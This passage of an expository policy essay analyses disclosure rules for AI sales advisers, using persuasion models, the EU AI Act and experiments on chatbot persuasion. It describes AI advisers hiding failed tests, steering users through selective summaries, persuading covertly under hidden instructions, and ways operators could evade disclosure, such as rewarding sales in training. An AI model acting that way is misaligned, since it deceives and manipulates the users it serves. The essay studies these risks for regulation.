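| Right 70% of the time | 30 | 30 | 60% | 0 |
| Right 80% of the time, no adviser | 24 | 14 | 38% | 0.10 |
| Right 80% of the time | 30 | 20 | 50% | 0.10 |
| Right 90% of the time | 30 | 10 | 40% | 0.20 |
| Always right | 30 | 0 | 30% | 0.30 |

A test that is right 70% of the time or less does not constrain the adviser. Passing it leaves users no more than 50% confident, so the test alone doesn't help them, and the adviser can still reach 60%. Above 70%, the test produces the same outcome as a floor on the adviser's overall accuracy set at the same level. The test is easier to enforce because the regulator can validate it once instead of interpreting millions of conversations. But it has the same weakness as the floor when the product suits few users.

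A mandate can lead the adviser to reveal more than the rule demands. Suppose users differ in how good a product must be before they buy it, and most have standards near the middle of the range. As expected quality goes up, sales rise slowly, then quickly, then slowly again. An unregulated adviser does best by stating the exact quality of weak products and grouping all the better ones together. Augias and Uhe prove that a stricter minimum for disclosure raises the cut-off between the two, so the adviser states the exact quality of more of the weaker products. This is probably because the mandate separates out some of the best products, which leaves fewer of them in the group to make mediocre ones look good.

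### Hidden tests

These calculations assume the adviser runs the compulsory test once. If it could run the 80% test three times for each user and show only a pass, then out of every 100 users, about 30 suited and 34 unsuited ones would see a pass, assuming independent errors. The product would then be suitable for 47% of the users who saw a pass, and a user who knew about the repeats would not buy on the basis of a pass.

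Users who don't suspect hidden tests do much worse. Suppose there is no compulsory test, the adviser uses its original compatibility check, which passes three in seven unsuitable products, and users who see a pass assume it was the only test and buy. If the adviser can secretly run the check up to five times, about 94% of unsuited users eventually see a pass. Almost 96% of all users buy, and the average user loses 0.36. A duty to report every test would be very valuable to these users because it would restore the original outcome, in which 60% buy and the average loss is zero.

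The effect of such a duty is less obvious for users who do suspect hidden tests. Dai, Fudenberg and Pei (2026), in *Bayesian Persuasion with Selective Disclosure*, study a sender that publicly commits to one test and may then run more in private, showing only the results it likes. The receiver doesn't know how many more the sender can run. They find that hidden tests damage the sender's credibility only if the sender could profit from a further good result after its best public test. In the product example, the adviser could not profit from one, because a user who is 50% confident already buys and the adviser has nothing more to sell her. The adviser can therefore still reach 60%, whatever users believe about hidden tests.

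The result changes if the adviser also sells a premium version. In Dai and colleagues' example, the sender earns 2 when the receiver is at least one-third confident and 3 when she is at least two-thirds confident, which could be the profits from a basic and a premium plan. Suppose the plans suit a quarter of users. If the adviser can run only one test, in public, it does best by making three-quarters of users exactly one-third confident that the plans suit them. It earns 1.5 per user, and users gain nothing. But if it can also test in secret, it will then run a second, accurate test on each of these users and show the result only when it is good, to sell the premium plan. Users who expect this will lose confidence when they see no second result, and may not buy even the basic plan.

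Dai and colleagues prove that the adviser always earns less than 1.5 if users think the number of hidden tests could take enough different values. If there is no limit on that number, one possible outcome is that the adviser reveals everything and earns 0.75, while users get the full value of the information. If users know the number of possible tests, the adviser can run that many, report them all and earn 1.5 again. An enforced duty to report every test would similarly make the adviser more credible. It would protect trusting users but could leave suspicious ones worse off.

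Mandatory disclosure is hard to enforce. Many drug companies must by law report clinical trials to the US Food and Drug Administration, but an analysis cited by Dai and colleagues found that only 40.9% of trials with results due in 2018 and 2019 met the one-year deadline. An AI adviser can run a comparison in seconds without leaving a public record, so hidden comparisons would be harder to find than unreported trials unless the operator had to log them.

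Strict enforcement can also discourage testing. In the earlier example of a product that suits 60% of users, everyone buys if there is no evidence. An adviser that tests the product and reports the results honestly sells to only 88 users in 100, so it sells more by not testing. The average gain then falls from 0.32 to 0.20, so the duty to disclose achieves nothing. This can't happen with a product that suits 30% of users, because nobody buys it without evidence.

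Dahm and colleagues find that inspections also weaken a firm's incentive to test. When inspectors find nothing, the public becomes more confident in a firm that has published no results, which makes having no results more attractive. A firm keeps testing only if its profits rise steeply enough with public confidence. The best fine may therefore be below the legal maximum, even though a higher fine would require fewer inspections.

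### When mandates backfire

A label can do harm by discouraging buyers from making better checks of their own. In Bilancini and Boncinelli's model, sellers can certify a trait that is only correlated with quality, such as "organic", while buyers can pay to find out the quality itself. In a simple version, a buyer gains 1 from a good product, loses 1 from a bad one and can check which it is at a cost of 0.1. She checks whenever she is between 10% and 90% confident that the product is good. If half of all products are good, she checks every time and gains 0.40 on average.

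Now suppose a mandatory label divides the products into two equal groups, with 95% good products in the first and 5% in the second. The user buys everything in the first group without checking and ignores the second. Her average gain rises to 0.45, but she now buys the few bad products in the first group and misses the few good ones in the second.

This encourages low-quality producers to enter the market with a good label, which makes the label less reliable. Users start checking again once its reliability falls to 90%. A market without labels can also reach 90% good products, because at that level users check often enough to keep bad producers from taking over. Bilancini and Boncinelli prove that when producers can enter and leave freely, a mandatory label cannot raise average quality or users' gains above the best level the market can reach without it. The label also raises production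 costs, because it stops producers from specializing in the cheapest combinations of quality and trait. The result holds only if checking is easy enough that users would do it without a label.

In Li and colleagues' model, a disclosure mandate can hurt buyers by keeping a product off the market. They compare a rule that makes the firm reveal that a harmful ingredient exists with full disclosure, which also makes it reveal the amount. Once the firm has entered the market, buyers are best off under full disclosure and worst off with no rule, while the firm's profits rank in the reverse order. Suppose a buyer unaware of the ingredient would pay up to 2 for a first unit, the maximum harm is 1, and the shares are ρ = 0.4 and Δ = 0.2 as before. The firm's expected profit is then about 0.79 without a rule and 0.73 under full disclosure. If the product costs 0.75 to launch, the firm would launch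 it without a rule but not under full disclosure. At some launch costs, the weaker rule is best for buyers because the firm would launch under it but not under full disclosure. But if the firm can pay to remove the ingredient, full disclosure gives it the strongest reason to do so.

Fines for false claims can also do harm, although they don't require disclosure. *Regulating Product Communication* (Janssen and Roy, 2019) models two competing firms that each know their own quality. Without fines, buyers ignore claims and judge quality by price. A high price reliably signals high quality only if low-quality firms earn enough at lower prices not to copy it. As a result, a low-quality firm takes the sale from a high-quality rival, even though the better product would create more value.

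A fine makes claims believable, so high-quality firms start paying to make them in order to compete. With a moderate fine, low-quality firms still have a strong incentive to imitate those claims, so they keep winning the same sales and society also bears the cost of the claims. A high enough fine shifts those sales to high-quality firms, but it is worthwhile only if honest claims are cheap to make. Suppose half of firms sell a high-quality product, worth 10 more than the low-quality one after production costs. A high-quality firm meets a low-quality rival half the time, so shifting those sales is worth at most 5 to society per high-quality firm. If making a credible claim costs more than 5, the best fine is zero. A fine that lowers total welfare can still benefit buyers, because competition lowers prices. If AI makes credible claims cheaper to communicate, high fines become easier to justify.

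### Whether people read and use disclosures

In all these models, at least some buyers understand what they are told. The law professors Omri Ben-Shahar and Carl Schneider argue that people seldom do. *The Failure of Mandated Disclosure* (Schneider and Ben-Shahar, 2010) reviews evidence that mandates fail to inform people or improve their decisions. Schneider and Ben-Shahar attribute this failure to the politics that produce the rules, the incentives of the companies that must follow them and, above all, people's limited ability to use the information. They also argue that mandates often harm the people they are supposed to help. *More Than You Wanted to Know* (Ben-Shahar, 2014) concludes that disclosure "does not work, cannot be fixed, and can do more harm than good".

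Part of their case is that there is too much to read. Whalen, in *Professor's book examines mandated disclosure*, gives the example of an iTunes user who was shown 15,000 words before a 99-cent download, which would take an hour to read at 250 words a minute. Bubb, in *TMI?*, retells a passage from their book about someone who tries to read every disclosure he meets in a day and has to pause the morning news to read the fine print in a commercial. Each document might be worth reading on its own, but lawmakers don't have to consider the others when they add one more.

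In the product example, users gain nothing from a test they don't read. If only one user in ten looks at the 80% test and the adviser can tell who does, it can use its unrestricted scheme on the other nine. The average gain then falls from 0.10 to 0.01.

The Regulatory Review's *Defending Disclosure* replies that Ben-Shahar and Schneider overreach and ignore many cases in which mandates seem to work. A likely example is a 1998 Los Angeles rule that made restaurants display their hygiene grade in the front window. Li and colleagues cite research that found hygiene scores rose, hospital admissions for food poisoning fell, and customers responded more to differences in hygiene. The grade gave customers one simple fact when they were choosing where to eat. But a television exposé had prompted the rule, so publicity may account for some of the effect.

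The restaurant case also shows how a mandate can help even when few people read the disclosures. A cleaner kitchen protects diners who never look at the card. Similarly, in Li and colleagues' model, a firm that sells to both informed and uninformed buyers lowers its price for everyone as more buyers learn about the harmful ingredient. These benefits depend on the seller treating everyone alike, so they shrink if an adviser can identify the few people who read disclosures and treat them better than the rest.

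Ben-Shahar and Schneider's objection is therefore strongest against long documents whose effects depend on each user reading them. In *The Failed Reign of Mandated Disclosure* (2015), they advise policymakers to work out which problems need a serious regulatory response and what kind would help. For some products, that may mean setting a minimum quality standard and requiring no disclosure.

### Who controls an AI summary

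An AI can read 15,000 words in seconds and pick out the two facts that matter to a particular user, which removes much of the problem of length. It can also help the user apply those facts, for example by working out what a loan would cost someone who expects to repay it early. When labels backfire, Bilancini and Boncinelli recommend reducing buyers' cost of acquiring information, and an AI summary could do that. In the simple version of their model, if the cost of a check falls from 0.1 to 0.01, users keep checking until they are 99% confident. The share of good products that a market with free entry can sustain then rises from 90% to 99%, and the average gain rises from 0.80 to 0.98.

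This assumes that the AI reports what it finds. If the adviser that earns money from the sale also writes the summary, the summary is part of its signal scheme. Suppose the result of the 80% test is on page 40 of a document that users never open. An adviser that is free to leave it out can return to its original scheme, with sales of 60% and an average gain of zero, without violating the duty to publish or saying anything false. Requiring the adviser to mention the result somewhere in the conversation might not help much either, since users can easily miss one failed test among the dozens of claims an AI can make.

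A user who knows about the test can protect herself by asking for the result. If the adviser may not lie, it has to give the result or refuse, and a refusal suggests that the result was a fail. Asking therefore restores the conditions for unravelling, but the unaware buyers in Li and colleagues' model would not know to ask, so a rule that relied on users' questions would not protect them.

The alternative is a summary from an AI that has no stake in the sale. It would need to read the compulsory facts directly, in a standard format, rather than rely on the adviser's account of them. With such a tool, even users who never read a disclosure would learn the test result, and the outcome would return to 50% and 0.10. But the company behind the tool must not earn more when users buy. If it took payments from sellers, it would have the same incentive as the adviser to leave out a failed test.

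## Disclosing that the adviser is an AI and what it was told to do

Regulators can also require disclosures about the adviser itself, because a user who knows that her adviser profits from a sale can question its summary or look for advice elsewhere. Identity disclosure means telling the user that the adviser is an AI. Intent disclosure means telling her what its operator has instructed it to achieve, such as selling a particular product. European law now requires identity disclosure from most chatbots. In experiments, identity disclosure has made almost no difference to how persuasive chatbots are, while intent disclosure has made a large difference.

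### What each disclosure tells the user

In the product example, neither disclosure changes anything, because users already know what the adviser wants. If users instead wrongly believe that the adviser is impartial and recommends the product only to people it suits, they buy whenever they get a recommendation, so the adviser recommends the product to everyone. All users buy, 70 in 100 regret it, and the average user loses 0.4.

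Identity disclosure would help these users only if they had mistaken the adviser for a human and would trust an AI less. It doesn't tell them whether the AI works for the buyer or the seller. Intent disclosure does, which corrects their actual mistake. If users believed the disclosure and drew the right conclusions, the adviser would return to its best scheme against informed users, with sales of 60% and an average gain of zero for users. If they also couldn't verify anything the adviser said, they would buy nothing, and their average gain would still be zero.

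Intent disclosure can therefore save trusting users a loss of 0.4, but it can't give them any of the 0.3 they would gain from good advice. It also doesn't reveal the signal scheme, so a user who learns that the adviser wants a sale still has to work out whether it recommends the product to everyone it doesn't suit or only to three in seven of them.

### What European law requires

Article 50 of the EU AI Act has applied to chatbots since 2 August 2026. The text in the European Commission's *Article 50* requires providers to design AI systems that interact directly with people so that those people "are informed that they are interacting with an AI system". The notice must be clear and come no later than the first interaction. Providers can omit it if a reasonably well-informed, observant and circumspect person would find it obvious that they are interacting with an AI. Some systems used in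 law enforcement are also exempt. The European Commission's *Transparency obligations under Article 50 of the AI Act* adds that the exception for obvious cases should be read narrowly, and that fines can reach €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover.

This duty does not cover the operator's aims. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the implementation of the transparency obligations for certain AI systems* (2026), which are not binding, describe the notice as telling users that the other party is artificial and not human. A provider can't bury the notice in the terms and conditions, and calling the chatbot an "assistant" is not enough. One prominent notice will usually do, but the Commission expects periodic reminders where users are more likely to be misled, such as in financial advice, insurance and health advice. Someone choosing an insurance policy would thus be told several times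 that the adviser is an AI, but not that the operator earns more from one policy than another.

Under the guidelines, AI agents that carry out tasks such as making bookings or negotiating contracts must also disclose whom they are acting for. A buyer negotiating with a seller's agent would therefore learn that the agent was acting for the seller, but not what the seller had told it to do.

Political advertisers in the EU have to disclose much more. *Regulation (EU) 2024/900* (2024) requires every political advertisement to carry a label that identifies it as one and names the sponsor and anyone who controls the sponsor. A more detailed notice must give the amounts paid and name the payer if it wasn't the sponsor. If the advertiser used personal data to target the message online, recipients must also be able to see the main targeting parameters and the reasoning behind them, including the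 groups targeted, the kinds of data used and whether an AI system did the targeting. These rules have applied in full since 10 October 2025, according to the European Commission.

The regulation also makes sponsors responsible for the accuracy of what they declare. A publisher that finds the information incomplete or wrong, and can't correct it without undue delay, must take the advertisement down. Online advertisements and their notices stay in a public repository for seven years after they last appear.

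The regulation does not cover chatbots as such or require sponsors to publish the instructions they gave their advertising agency. The public has little need for those instructions, because the label already discloses an intent to persuade and anyone can read the whole advertisement. A chatbot writes something different for every user, so its instructions are the closest equivalent to the text of an advertisement.

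### Experiments with labels and stated intent

Rauchfleisch and Jungherr (2026), in *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots*, compared the two kinds of disclosure in the week before Article 50 took effect. They asked 1,500 British adults to each rate one of 60 policies from 0 to 100, chat about it with an AI for two to six rounds, and rate it again. They instructed the chatbot to persuade participants with facts and evidence without revealing that goal.

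One group saw no label. A second group first saw a card saying they were about to talk to an AI chatbot, and a banner repeated this throughout the conversation. A third group saw the same card with added text giving the position the chatbot would argue for, the instructions it had received, and the fact that these told it to hide its goal. All three groups used the same chatbot, and the server running it had no information about which group a participant was in.

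Attitudes moved 12.6 points toward the chatbot's position with no label, 13.1 points with the AI label and 6.3 points with the intent disclosure. After adjusting for participants' initial attitudes, Rauchfleisch and Jungherr estimate the effect of the AI label at 0.06 points, with a 90% interval from −2.0 to 2.1. Of the participants who saw the label, 98% remembered it afterwards, but it gave them little new information. In the group without a label, 98% knew that they had been talking to an AI, and 30% remembered a label that had not been there.

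Rauchfleisch and Jungherr cite two earlier studies with similar results. In *Labeling messages as AI-generated does not reduce their persuasive effects*, Gallegos, Shani and colleagues (2026) found that labels did not make written messages less persuasive. Boissin, Costello and colleagues (2025) studied AI conversations that weaken belief in conspiracy theories and found them about equally persuasive whether people thought they were talking to an AI or to a human. An AI label may still be useful where people can't tell whether they're dealing with an AI, as in some phone calls and emails, but knowing doesn't seem to make them much harder to persuade.

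The intent disclosure reduced the shift by 6.8 points compared with the label alone (95% interval 4.4 to 9.3), and the estimated effect went in the same direction for all 60 policies. Participants who saw it came up with more counterarguments and found the conversation more manipulative. They did not leave sooner, and they wrote slightly more messages than the group without a label. Only 79% of them remembered the disclosure. Among those who did, the reduction was about 8.6 points in an exploratory estimate, so inattention explains only part of the remaining influence.

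The card combined several facts, so the experiment can't show which of them mattered. Participants without a label already scored about 4.6 out of 7 on a measure of whether they had noticed the chatbot trying to persuade them, and the intent disclosure raised this by only about 0.6. Perhaps participants were put off by learning that the chatbot had been instructed to hide its goal. If so, an operator could weaken the disclosure by dropping that instruction and keeping the rest.

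Orchinik and Rand (2026), in *A light-touch AI literacy intervention helps protect against AI political persuasion*, tested a less specific message. They warned people that language models can be "prompted" to persuade or manipulate and may present information selectively, without mentioning the chatbot participants were about to use. Across two experiments, 3,208 Americans then talked to a chatbot that argued against their initial view, or in a randomly chosen direction if they started near the middle of the scale.

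In the first experiment, 1,992 people discussed housing policy with GPT-4.1. The general warning reduced the chatbot's influence by 1.8 points on a 100-point scale (95% interval 0.7 to 2.9). In the second, 1,216 people discussed one of 15 political questions with Grok 4.5. Some saw only the general warning, while others also learned which side the chatbot was told to argue for.

| Warning in the second experiment | Reduction in attitude change | 95% interval |
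|---|---|---|
| General warning | 3.2 points | −0.04 to 6.5 |
| General warning plus the chatbot's direction | 3.5 points | 0.1 to 6.9 |

Naming the direction made no significant difference, but the experiment was too small to rule out a difference of about three points either way.

Combining both experiments, Orchinik and Rand estimate that warnings cut attitude change by 48% (95% interval 37% to 60%), close to the effect of the much more detailed card in the British experiment. The true percentage may be higher, because some of the change the chatbot seemed to cause would have happened anyway. People who give extreme answers tend to give more moderate ones when asked again, and the chatbot usually argued against their initial view.

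If a general warning works nearly as well as a specific one, regulators could require the general warning without finding out what each operator had told its chatbot, and operators would have nothing to misreport. But users would see the same warning whether the adviser was impartial or steered them. In the product example, an impartial adviser is worth 0.3 to the average user, who would lose all of that if the warning led her to ignore the adviser.

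Neither study tested whether people discount bad advice more than good advice. When Rauchfleisch and Jungherr had a language model check the 12,681 factual claims in their conversations, it rated 95.7% as accurate, so their disclosure mostly weakened the influence of true, if one-sided, information. Orchinik and Rand found no significant drop in people's trust in generative AI as a whole, which is encouraging because it suggests the suspicion doesn't spread far beyond the conversation. But if every chatbot carried the same warning, people would be suspicious in each conversation even without that spread.

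### How much harm covert persuasion does

In these experiments, everyone had a conversation about the topic on which the chatbot was meant to persuade them. Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026), in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, studied a chatbot that had to wait for an opportunity. They built their own chatbot platform and recruited 3,160 registered voters from three US states, who used it for four weeks before the experiment began. For the next eight weeks, 1,422 of them used a version with a hidden instruction to argue against their view on universal basic income, a regular cash payment to everyone. The instruction allowed this only when the subject came up naturally, in one or two sentences and at most once per conversation. The others used an ordinary version, and 632 of them were assigned one openly persuasive conversation about basic income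 at the end.

Eight weeks of covert argument moved opinion by 0.034 standard deviations, while the single open conversation moved it by 0.36. Measured as support for a payment of $1,500 a month, the shift was about 1 percentage point (95% interval −1.6 to 3.7) for the covert argument and 21 points for the open conversation.

One reason for the gap is that the covert chatbot rarely had an opening to bring up basic income. It did so in about 3.4% of conversations, and 40% of the participants assigned to it never saw a mention, even though Velez and colleagues had added economic news and suggested topics to create more openings. Rarity doesn't fully explain the gap, because the estimated effect on people who did encounter the argument was 0.068 standard deviations, still less than a fifth of the effect of the open conversation. A passing mention is also much weaker than a sustained argument,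 and the covert chatbot's relevant sentences came to a median of 54 words per conversation, compared with 212 in the open chat.

So when an operator wants to push a view on a subject that users seldom raise, disclosure may prevent little harm. Users with the covert version rated the chatbot as slightly more biased and were less willing to recommend it or keep using it, which gives companies a commercial reason for restraint. The experiment may understate what a determined company could do, since the researchers only changed the chatbot's instructions and did not train it to persuade. All participants had also agreed to join a study that might expose them to persuasive information, so in a sense they had received a general warning.

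Another problem is that people can evidently recognize an attempt to persuade them and still be persuaded. In the open conversation, the chatbot moved support by 21 points even though participants rated it as far more likely to be trying to persuade them than a chatbot that talked about autumn, a difference of 1.55 standard deviations.

Shopping advice combines the most worrying features of both conditions. The user raises the subject, so the adviser doesn't have to wait for an opening, and it can steer her without obvious advocacy by choosing what to compare. The small effect of covert political argument is therefore weak evidence that hidden sales instructions would be harmless.

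### What an intent disclosure rule could achieve

In both sets of experiments, disclosure removed about half of the chatbot's influence. A similar rule would not necessarily halve unsuitable sales. In the product example, a recommendation raises a user's confidence from 30% to 100% if she thinks the adviser is impartial. If disclosure halved that increase, she would be 65% confident and would still buy.

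The adviser can also adapt to users' suspicion. Suppose users think there is a probability h that the adviser is impartial, and know the scheme it uses if it isn't. In reality it is not impartial, and it recommends the product to everyone it suits and to a fraction x of the others. A user who gets a recommendation then puts the probability that the product suits her at

0.3 / (0.3 + 0.7(1 − h)x)

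She buys as long as this is at least one half, so x can be as high as 3/(7(1 − h)). Once h reaches 4/7, the adviser can recommend the product to everyone.

| Probability users give to the adviser being impartial | Share who buy | Average user's gain |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 100% | −0.4 |
| 60% | 100% | −0.4 |
| 50% | 90% | −0.3 |
| 25% | 70% | −0.1 |
| 0% | 60% | 0 |

A disclosure that cut users' trust from 100% to 50% would reduce sales by only a tenth and prevent only a quarter of the average loss. It would constrain the adviser, but users would still be worse off than with no advice. The experiments can't show how much trust a real adviser would recover by adapting, because Rauchfleisch and Jungherr withheld from their chatbot which users had seen the disclosure. A commercial adviser would have this information, because all its users would have seen a disclosure, and its operator could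 test thousands of ways to win back their trust.

Users might also pay less attention over time. The British participants saw the card once and had to keep it open for at least ten seconds. Rauchfleisch and Jungherr note that the effect may weaken as people get used to such cards, and the European Commission warns of "banner blindness" even for simple AI notices.

The disclosure in the experiment was also certain to be accurate, because the researchers wrote the chatbot's instructions and then quoted them. A company describing its own conduct could truthfully state that its adviser "helps customers find products they will love". It could also keep the instructions neutral and reward the model for completed sales during training, which would leave no sales instruction to disclose. Rauchfleisch and Jungherr conclude that such disclosures should be binding and auditable. A rule would also have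 to cover what the company rewarded the system for during training. The duties on political sponsors are only a partial model, because it is much easier to verify who paid for an advertisement than what a company trained a model to do.

An intent disclosure rule might do more good through its effect on companies. Participants who saw the chatbot's instructions considered the campaign's methods less acceptable and wanted stronger penalties for the campaign. A company that had to publish its instructions would have a reason to write ones it could defend, which would protect even users who never read them. But the same reaction gives a company that wants to steer users a stronger motive to hide that intent.

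Finally, these studies measured political attitudes rather than purchases, and their participants, like those of Hackenburg and colleagues, had no money of their own at stake. Shoppers may be more careful, and those who use a store's own chatbot probably assume that it is meant to sell them something. Rauchfleisch and Jungherr cite earlier research finding that disclosure adds little when the intent to persuade is already obvious. Disclosure would be more informative on a general-purpose assistant that users believe to be neutral.

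But shoppers may also be less able to use the disclosure. Someone who learns that a chatbot was told to change her mind about housing policy can argue back from her own views, while someone choosing insurance may know only what the adviser has told her. If she can't get a second opinion, she can act on the disclosure only by buying less often, and she will turn down suitable policies along with unsuitable ones.

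## Disclosing who pays the adviser

Conflict disclosure means telling the user who pays the adviser and for what. It can be more useful than a statement of intent, which gives the user equal reason to doubt every recommendation. If a user learns that an adviser earns $5 from one insurance policy and $1 from another, she knows which recommendation to question.

The argument for such a rule is that a user who knows about a bias can allow for it. As Loewenstein, Cain and Sah (2011) explain in *The Limits of Transparency*, perfectly rational users would discount conflicted advice, so advisers who wanted to be believed would have a reason to avoid conflicts. Cain, in *The Dirt on Coming Clean*, a doctoral dissertation, identifies three premises behind this argument:

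1. The user can estimate how much the payment has influenced the advice.
2. She can correct for that influence.
3. Disclosure has no harmful effects of its own that she fails to correct.

Even the estimate is difficult because a disclosed commission, like a disclosed sales instruction, doesn't reveal the signal scheme. In the product example, a recommendation could be right 75%, 50% or 30% of the time, depending on how many unsuited users receive one, and the same disclosure would be true in all three cases.

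### How disclosure changes what the adviser reveals

Users who interpret a disclosure perfectly can still lose from it if the adviser responds by revealing less about the product. Onuchic (2025), in *Advisors with Hidden Motives*, models a user who knows neither the product's value to her nor the adviser's profit from selling it. The adviser has evidence of the value and commits in advance to a rule for when to show it. The user then buys if the product's expected value is higher than that of her best alternative. The adviser doesn't know the value of that alternative, only the demand curve, which gives the probability of a sale at each expected value of the product.

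If P(y) is the probability of selling a product with profit y, the adviser's average earnings are

E[y P(y)] = E[y] E[P(y)] + Cov(y, P(y))

The first term grows with total sales. The second grows when sales shift from less profitable products to more profitable ones. Onuchic proves that the best rule shows the evidence only when

(x − x̄)(y − ȳ(x)) ≥ 0

where x̄ is the value a user expects after silence and ȳ(x) is a profit threshold that depends on the demand curve. In words, the adviser reveals the value when value and profit are both high or both low. It says nothing about poor products that pay well or good products that pay badly. Users can't tell which kind of product the silence conceals, so they buy too many of the poor ones and too few of the good ones.

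Suppose a product is worth either $100 or nothing to the user, and a sale earns the adviser either $5 or $1. The four combinations are equally likely. Everyone buys a product they know is worth $100, and nobody buys one they know is worthless. If the adviser says nothing, users expect a value of $50, and 37.5% of them buy. Demand is then convex, meaning that sales rise slowly at first, then faster, as expected value increases.

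An adviser that always showed the evidence would earn $1.50 on average. If it instead stays silent about worthless products that pay it $5 and good products that pay it $1, it gives up a guaranteed $1 sale on the good ones for a 37.5% chance of selling either kind of product. Together these chances are worth 0.375 × ($5 + $1) = $2.25, so its average earnings rise to $1.81.

Now suppose the adviser must disclose its commission on each product. Users then judge products that pay the adviser $5 separately from those that pay it $1, so the adviser can no longer use silence about one kind to sell the other. It can only maximize sales at each commission. On average, half of users buy when the adviser shows the evidence and 37.5% buy when it stays silent, so it reveals everything.

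Disclosing the commission has the opposite effect if 62.5% of users would buy at an expected value of $50. Demand is then concave, and the adviser sells more by withholding evidence than by revealing it. It still reveals evidence in half the cases when its commission is hidden, because that lets it steer users to the $5 products. Once it has to disclose the commission, it has no reason to reveal any evidence.

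| Share who buy after silence | Commission | Cases in which the adviser shows the evidence | Adviser's average earnings | Average value of the advice to a user |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 37.5% (convex demand) | Hidden | Half | $1.81 | $6.25 |
| 37.5% (convex demand) | Disclosed | All | $1.50 | $12.50 |
| 62.5% (concave demand) | Hidden | Half | $2.19 | $6.25 |
| 62.5% (concave demand) | Disclosed | None | $1.88 | $0 |

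The last column compares each user's result with what she would get without advice. The assumed share of users who buy is (q + q²)/2 in the first market and (3q − q²)/2 in the second, where q is the expected value divided by $100.

Onuchic links the shape of demand to competition. When users have many alternatives, a product has to be very good to beat them all, which makes demand convex. Conflict disclosure should therefore work best where users can choose among many sellers, and it could do harm where they have few other options.

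The risk disappears if the adviser can't commit to a rule in advance and instead decides what to show after seeing the facts. If it profits from every sale, unravelling already forces it to reveal everything. If it sometimes wants to prevent a sale, perhaps because a rival product pays more, silence could hide either bad news about a product it wants to sell or good news about one it doesn't. Disclosing the profit removes this ambiguity, and Onuchic shows that the adviser then reveals all its evidence, whatever the shape of demand. The case without commitment may be the more realistic one for AI advisers, since users rarely see the policy behind the advice.

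However, this result depends on users knowing that the adviser has evidence. *Mandatory disclosure of conflicts of interest* (2022) considers an expert who may have no evidence. A user who knows that the expert wants a high estimate takes silence as a sign of bad news. If the expert had nothing to report, her estimate ends up too low. Disclosing a small bias can therefore hurt users when the expert rarely has evidence.

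Users also can't verify much of what an adviser tells them. Li and Madarász (2008), in *When mandatory disclosure hurts*, study an expert whose claims can't be checked and whose bias the listener may not know. In many cases, both sides do better if the bias stays hidden. Hiding it lets a strongly biased expert communicate more precisely, probably because a listener unsure of the bias still has some reason to pay attention. If experts may be biased in opposite directions, a less biased one can benefit too. These results suggest combining conflict disclosure with a duty to show evidence, since disclosure is most likely to backfire when advice comes without evidence.

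### Experiments with human advisers

In these models, users at least draw the right conclusions from a disclosure. Cain, Loewenstein and Moore (2005) tested whether real people do. They asked students to guess the value of six jars of coins. The guessers saw each jar for about ten seconds and received a suggestion from an adviser who had examined it closely and knew that it held between $10 and $30. Guessers earned more for accurate guesses. Some advisers also earned more if the guess was accurate, while others earned more if it was too high. For some of these conflicted advisers, a note in large type under the suggestion disclosed the incentive.

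In *When Sunlight Fails to Disinfect*, Cain, Loewenstein and Moore (2011) used a more realistic task in which people guessed the sale prices of four houses in Pittsburgh. Advisers saw the prices of comparable houses, kept the same partner for all four rounds and wrote out the disclosure by hand. Cain's dissertation gives detailed results for both tasks, with 147 participants in the jar task and 261 in the house task. The true values averaged $18.16 for the jars and about $190,400 for the houses.

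| Task | Adviser earned more for | Incentive disclosed? | Average advice | Average guess | Guesser's earnings per round |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coin jars | Accurate guesses | Yes | $16.48 | $14.21 | $1.64 |
| Coin jars | High guesses | No | $20.16 | $16.81 | $1.59 |
| Coin jars | High guesses | Yes | $24.16 | $18.14 | $1.25 |
| Houses | Accurate guesses | Yes | $204,640 | $203,835 | $1.86 |
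| Houses | High guesses | No | $236,138 | $221,209 | $1.37 |
| Houses | High guesses | Yes | $255,394 | $229,605 | $0.87 |

Disclosure made guessers more skeptical, but not by enough to offset how much more the advisers exaggerated. In the house task, the average advice rose by about $19,000, but guessers discounted it by only about $11,000 more. The guessers' earnings fell by more than a third.

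The coin-jar result is weaker than it looks because participants tended to undervalue the jars, so inflated advice sometimes pulled guesses toward the truth. With disclosure, the average guess was almost exactly right, but guessers earned less because their individual guesses were further off. The house task largely avoids this problem. Its drop in earnings was statistically significant, but the rise in the average guess was not, so the loss probably came from guesses being both higher and more scattered.

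Cain and colleagues suggest two reasons why advisers exaggerate more after disclosure. Some may inflate their advice because they expect the listener to discount it. Others may feel less guilty about misleading someone who has been warned, which psychologists call moral licensing. In follow-up studies that Loewenstein and colleagues describe, participants judged biased advice less unethical if a disclosure came first. The evidence on deliberate compensation was more mixed. Many of the advisers who changed their advice after disclosure exaggerated more, but a smaller group became more careful because they expected listeners to dismiss obvious exaggeration.

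Listeners discount too little partly because a number can influence them even when they know it is unreliable. In an experiment described in the dissertation, 112 students answered factual questions, such as the size of the US population, after seeing a suggested answer that was 50% too high or too low. Some read that the suggestion came from someone who wanted them to answer too high or too low. These warnings had no significant effect on their answers.

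Other researchers have found no harm from disclosure. *Disclosing advisor's interests neither hurts nor helps* reports an experiment in which deception and mistrust were equally common with and without disclosure, and advisers did not find deception more acceptable after disclosing. The harm therefore seems to depend on the setting, but this result doesn't support the idea that disclosure protects people.

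### Pressure to follow distrusted advice

People may also follow advice they have correctly learned to distrust. In *The Burden of Disclosure*, Sah, Loewenstein and Cain (2013) asked people to choose between two dice lotteries, one with clearly better prizes. Advisers with a conflict of interest got their own roll only if the chooser took the worse lottery. Choosers could see all the prizes and made their decision in front of the adviser.

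Without disclosure, 53% of choosers who received bad advice followed it. When the adviser had to write out the conflict of interest, 81% did. In a second experiment with more valuable prizes, the share rose from 36% to 82%. Choosers who saw the disclosure trusted the advice less but felt more pressure to help the adviser and more discomfort about refusing. Once they knew what the adviser stood to gain, turning down the recommendation meant openly denying the adviser that gain.

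A third experiment compared disclosure by the adviser with a private note from the researchers. When the adviser disclosed the conflict, 84% of people followed the bad advice, compared with 52% when the note disclosed it. Almost the same share as that 52% had followed bad advice in the first experiment without any disclosure, so the private note seems to have avoided the extra pressure without giving people much protection. Sah and colleagues also found that people felt less pressure if they could decide in private or change their minds later.

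### When disclosure has worked

*Do Conflict of Interest Disclosures Facilitate Public Trust?* (Cain and Banker, 2020) reviews several experiments in which disclosure had better results. Koch and Schmidt found that disclosure reduced bias when listeners got feedback and advisers could build a reputation. Church and Kuang found the same when listeners could punish bad advice, and Sah found it when advisers worked under a norm of putting clients first.

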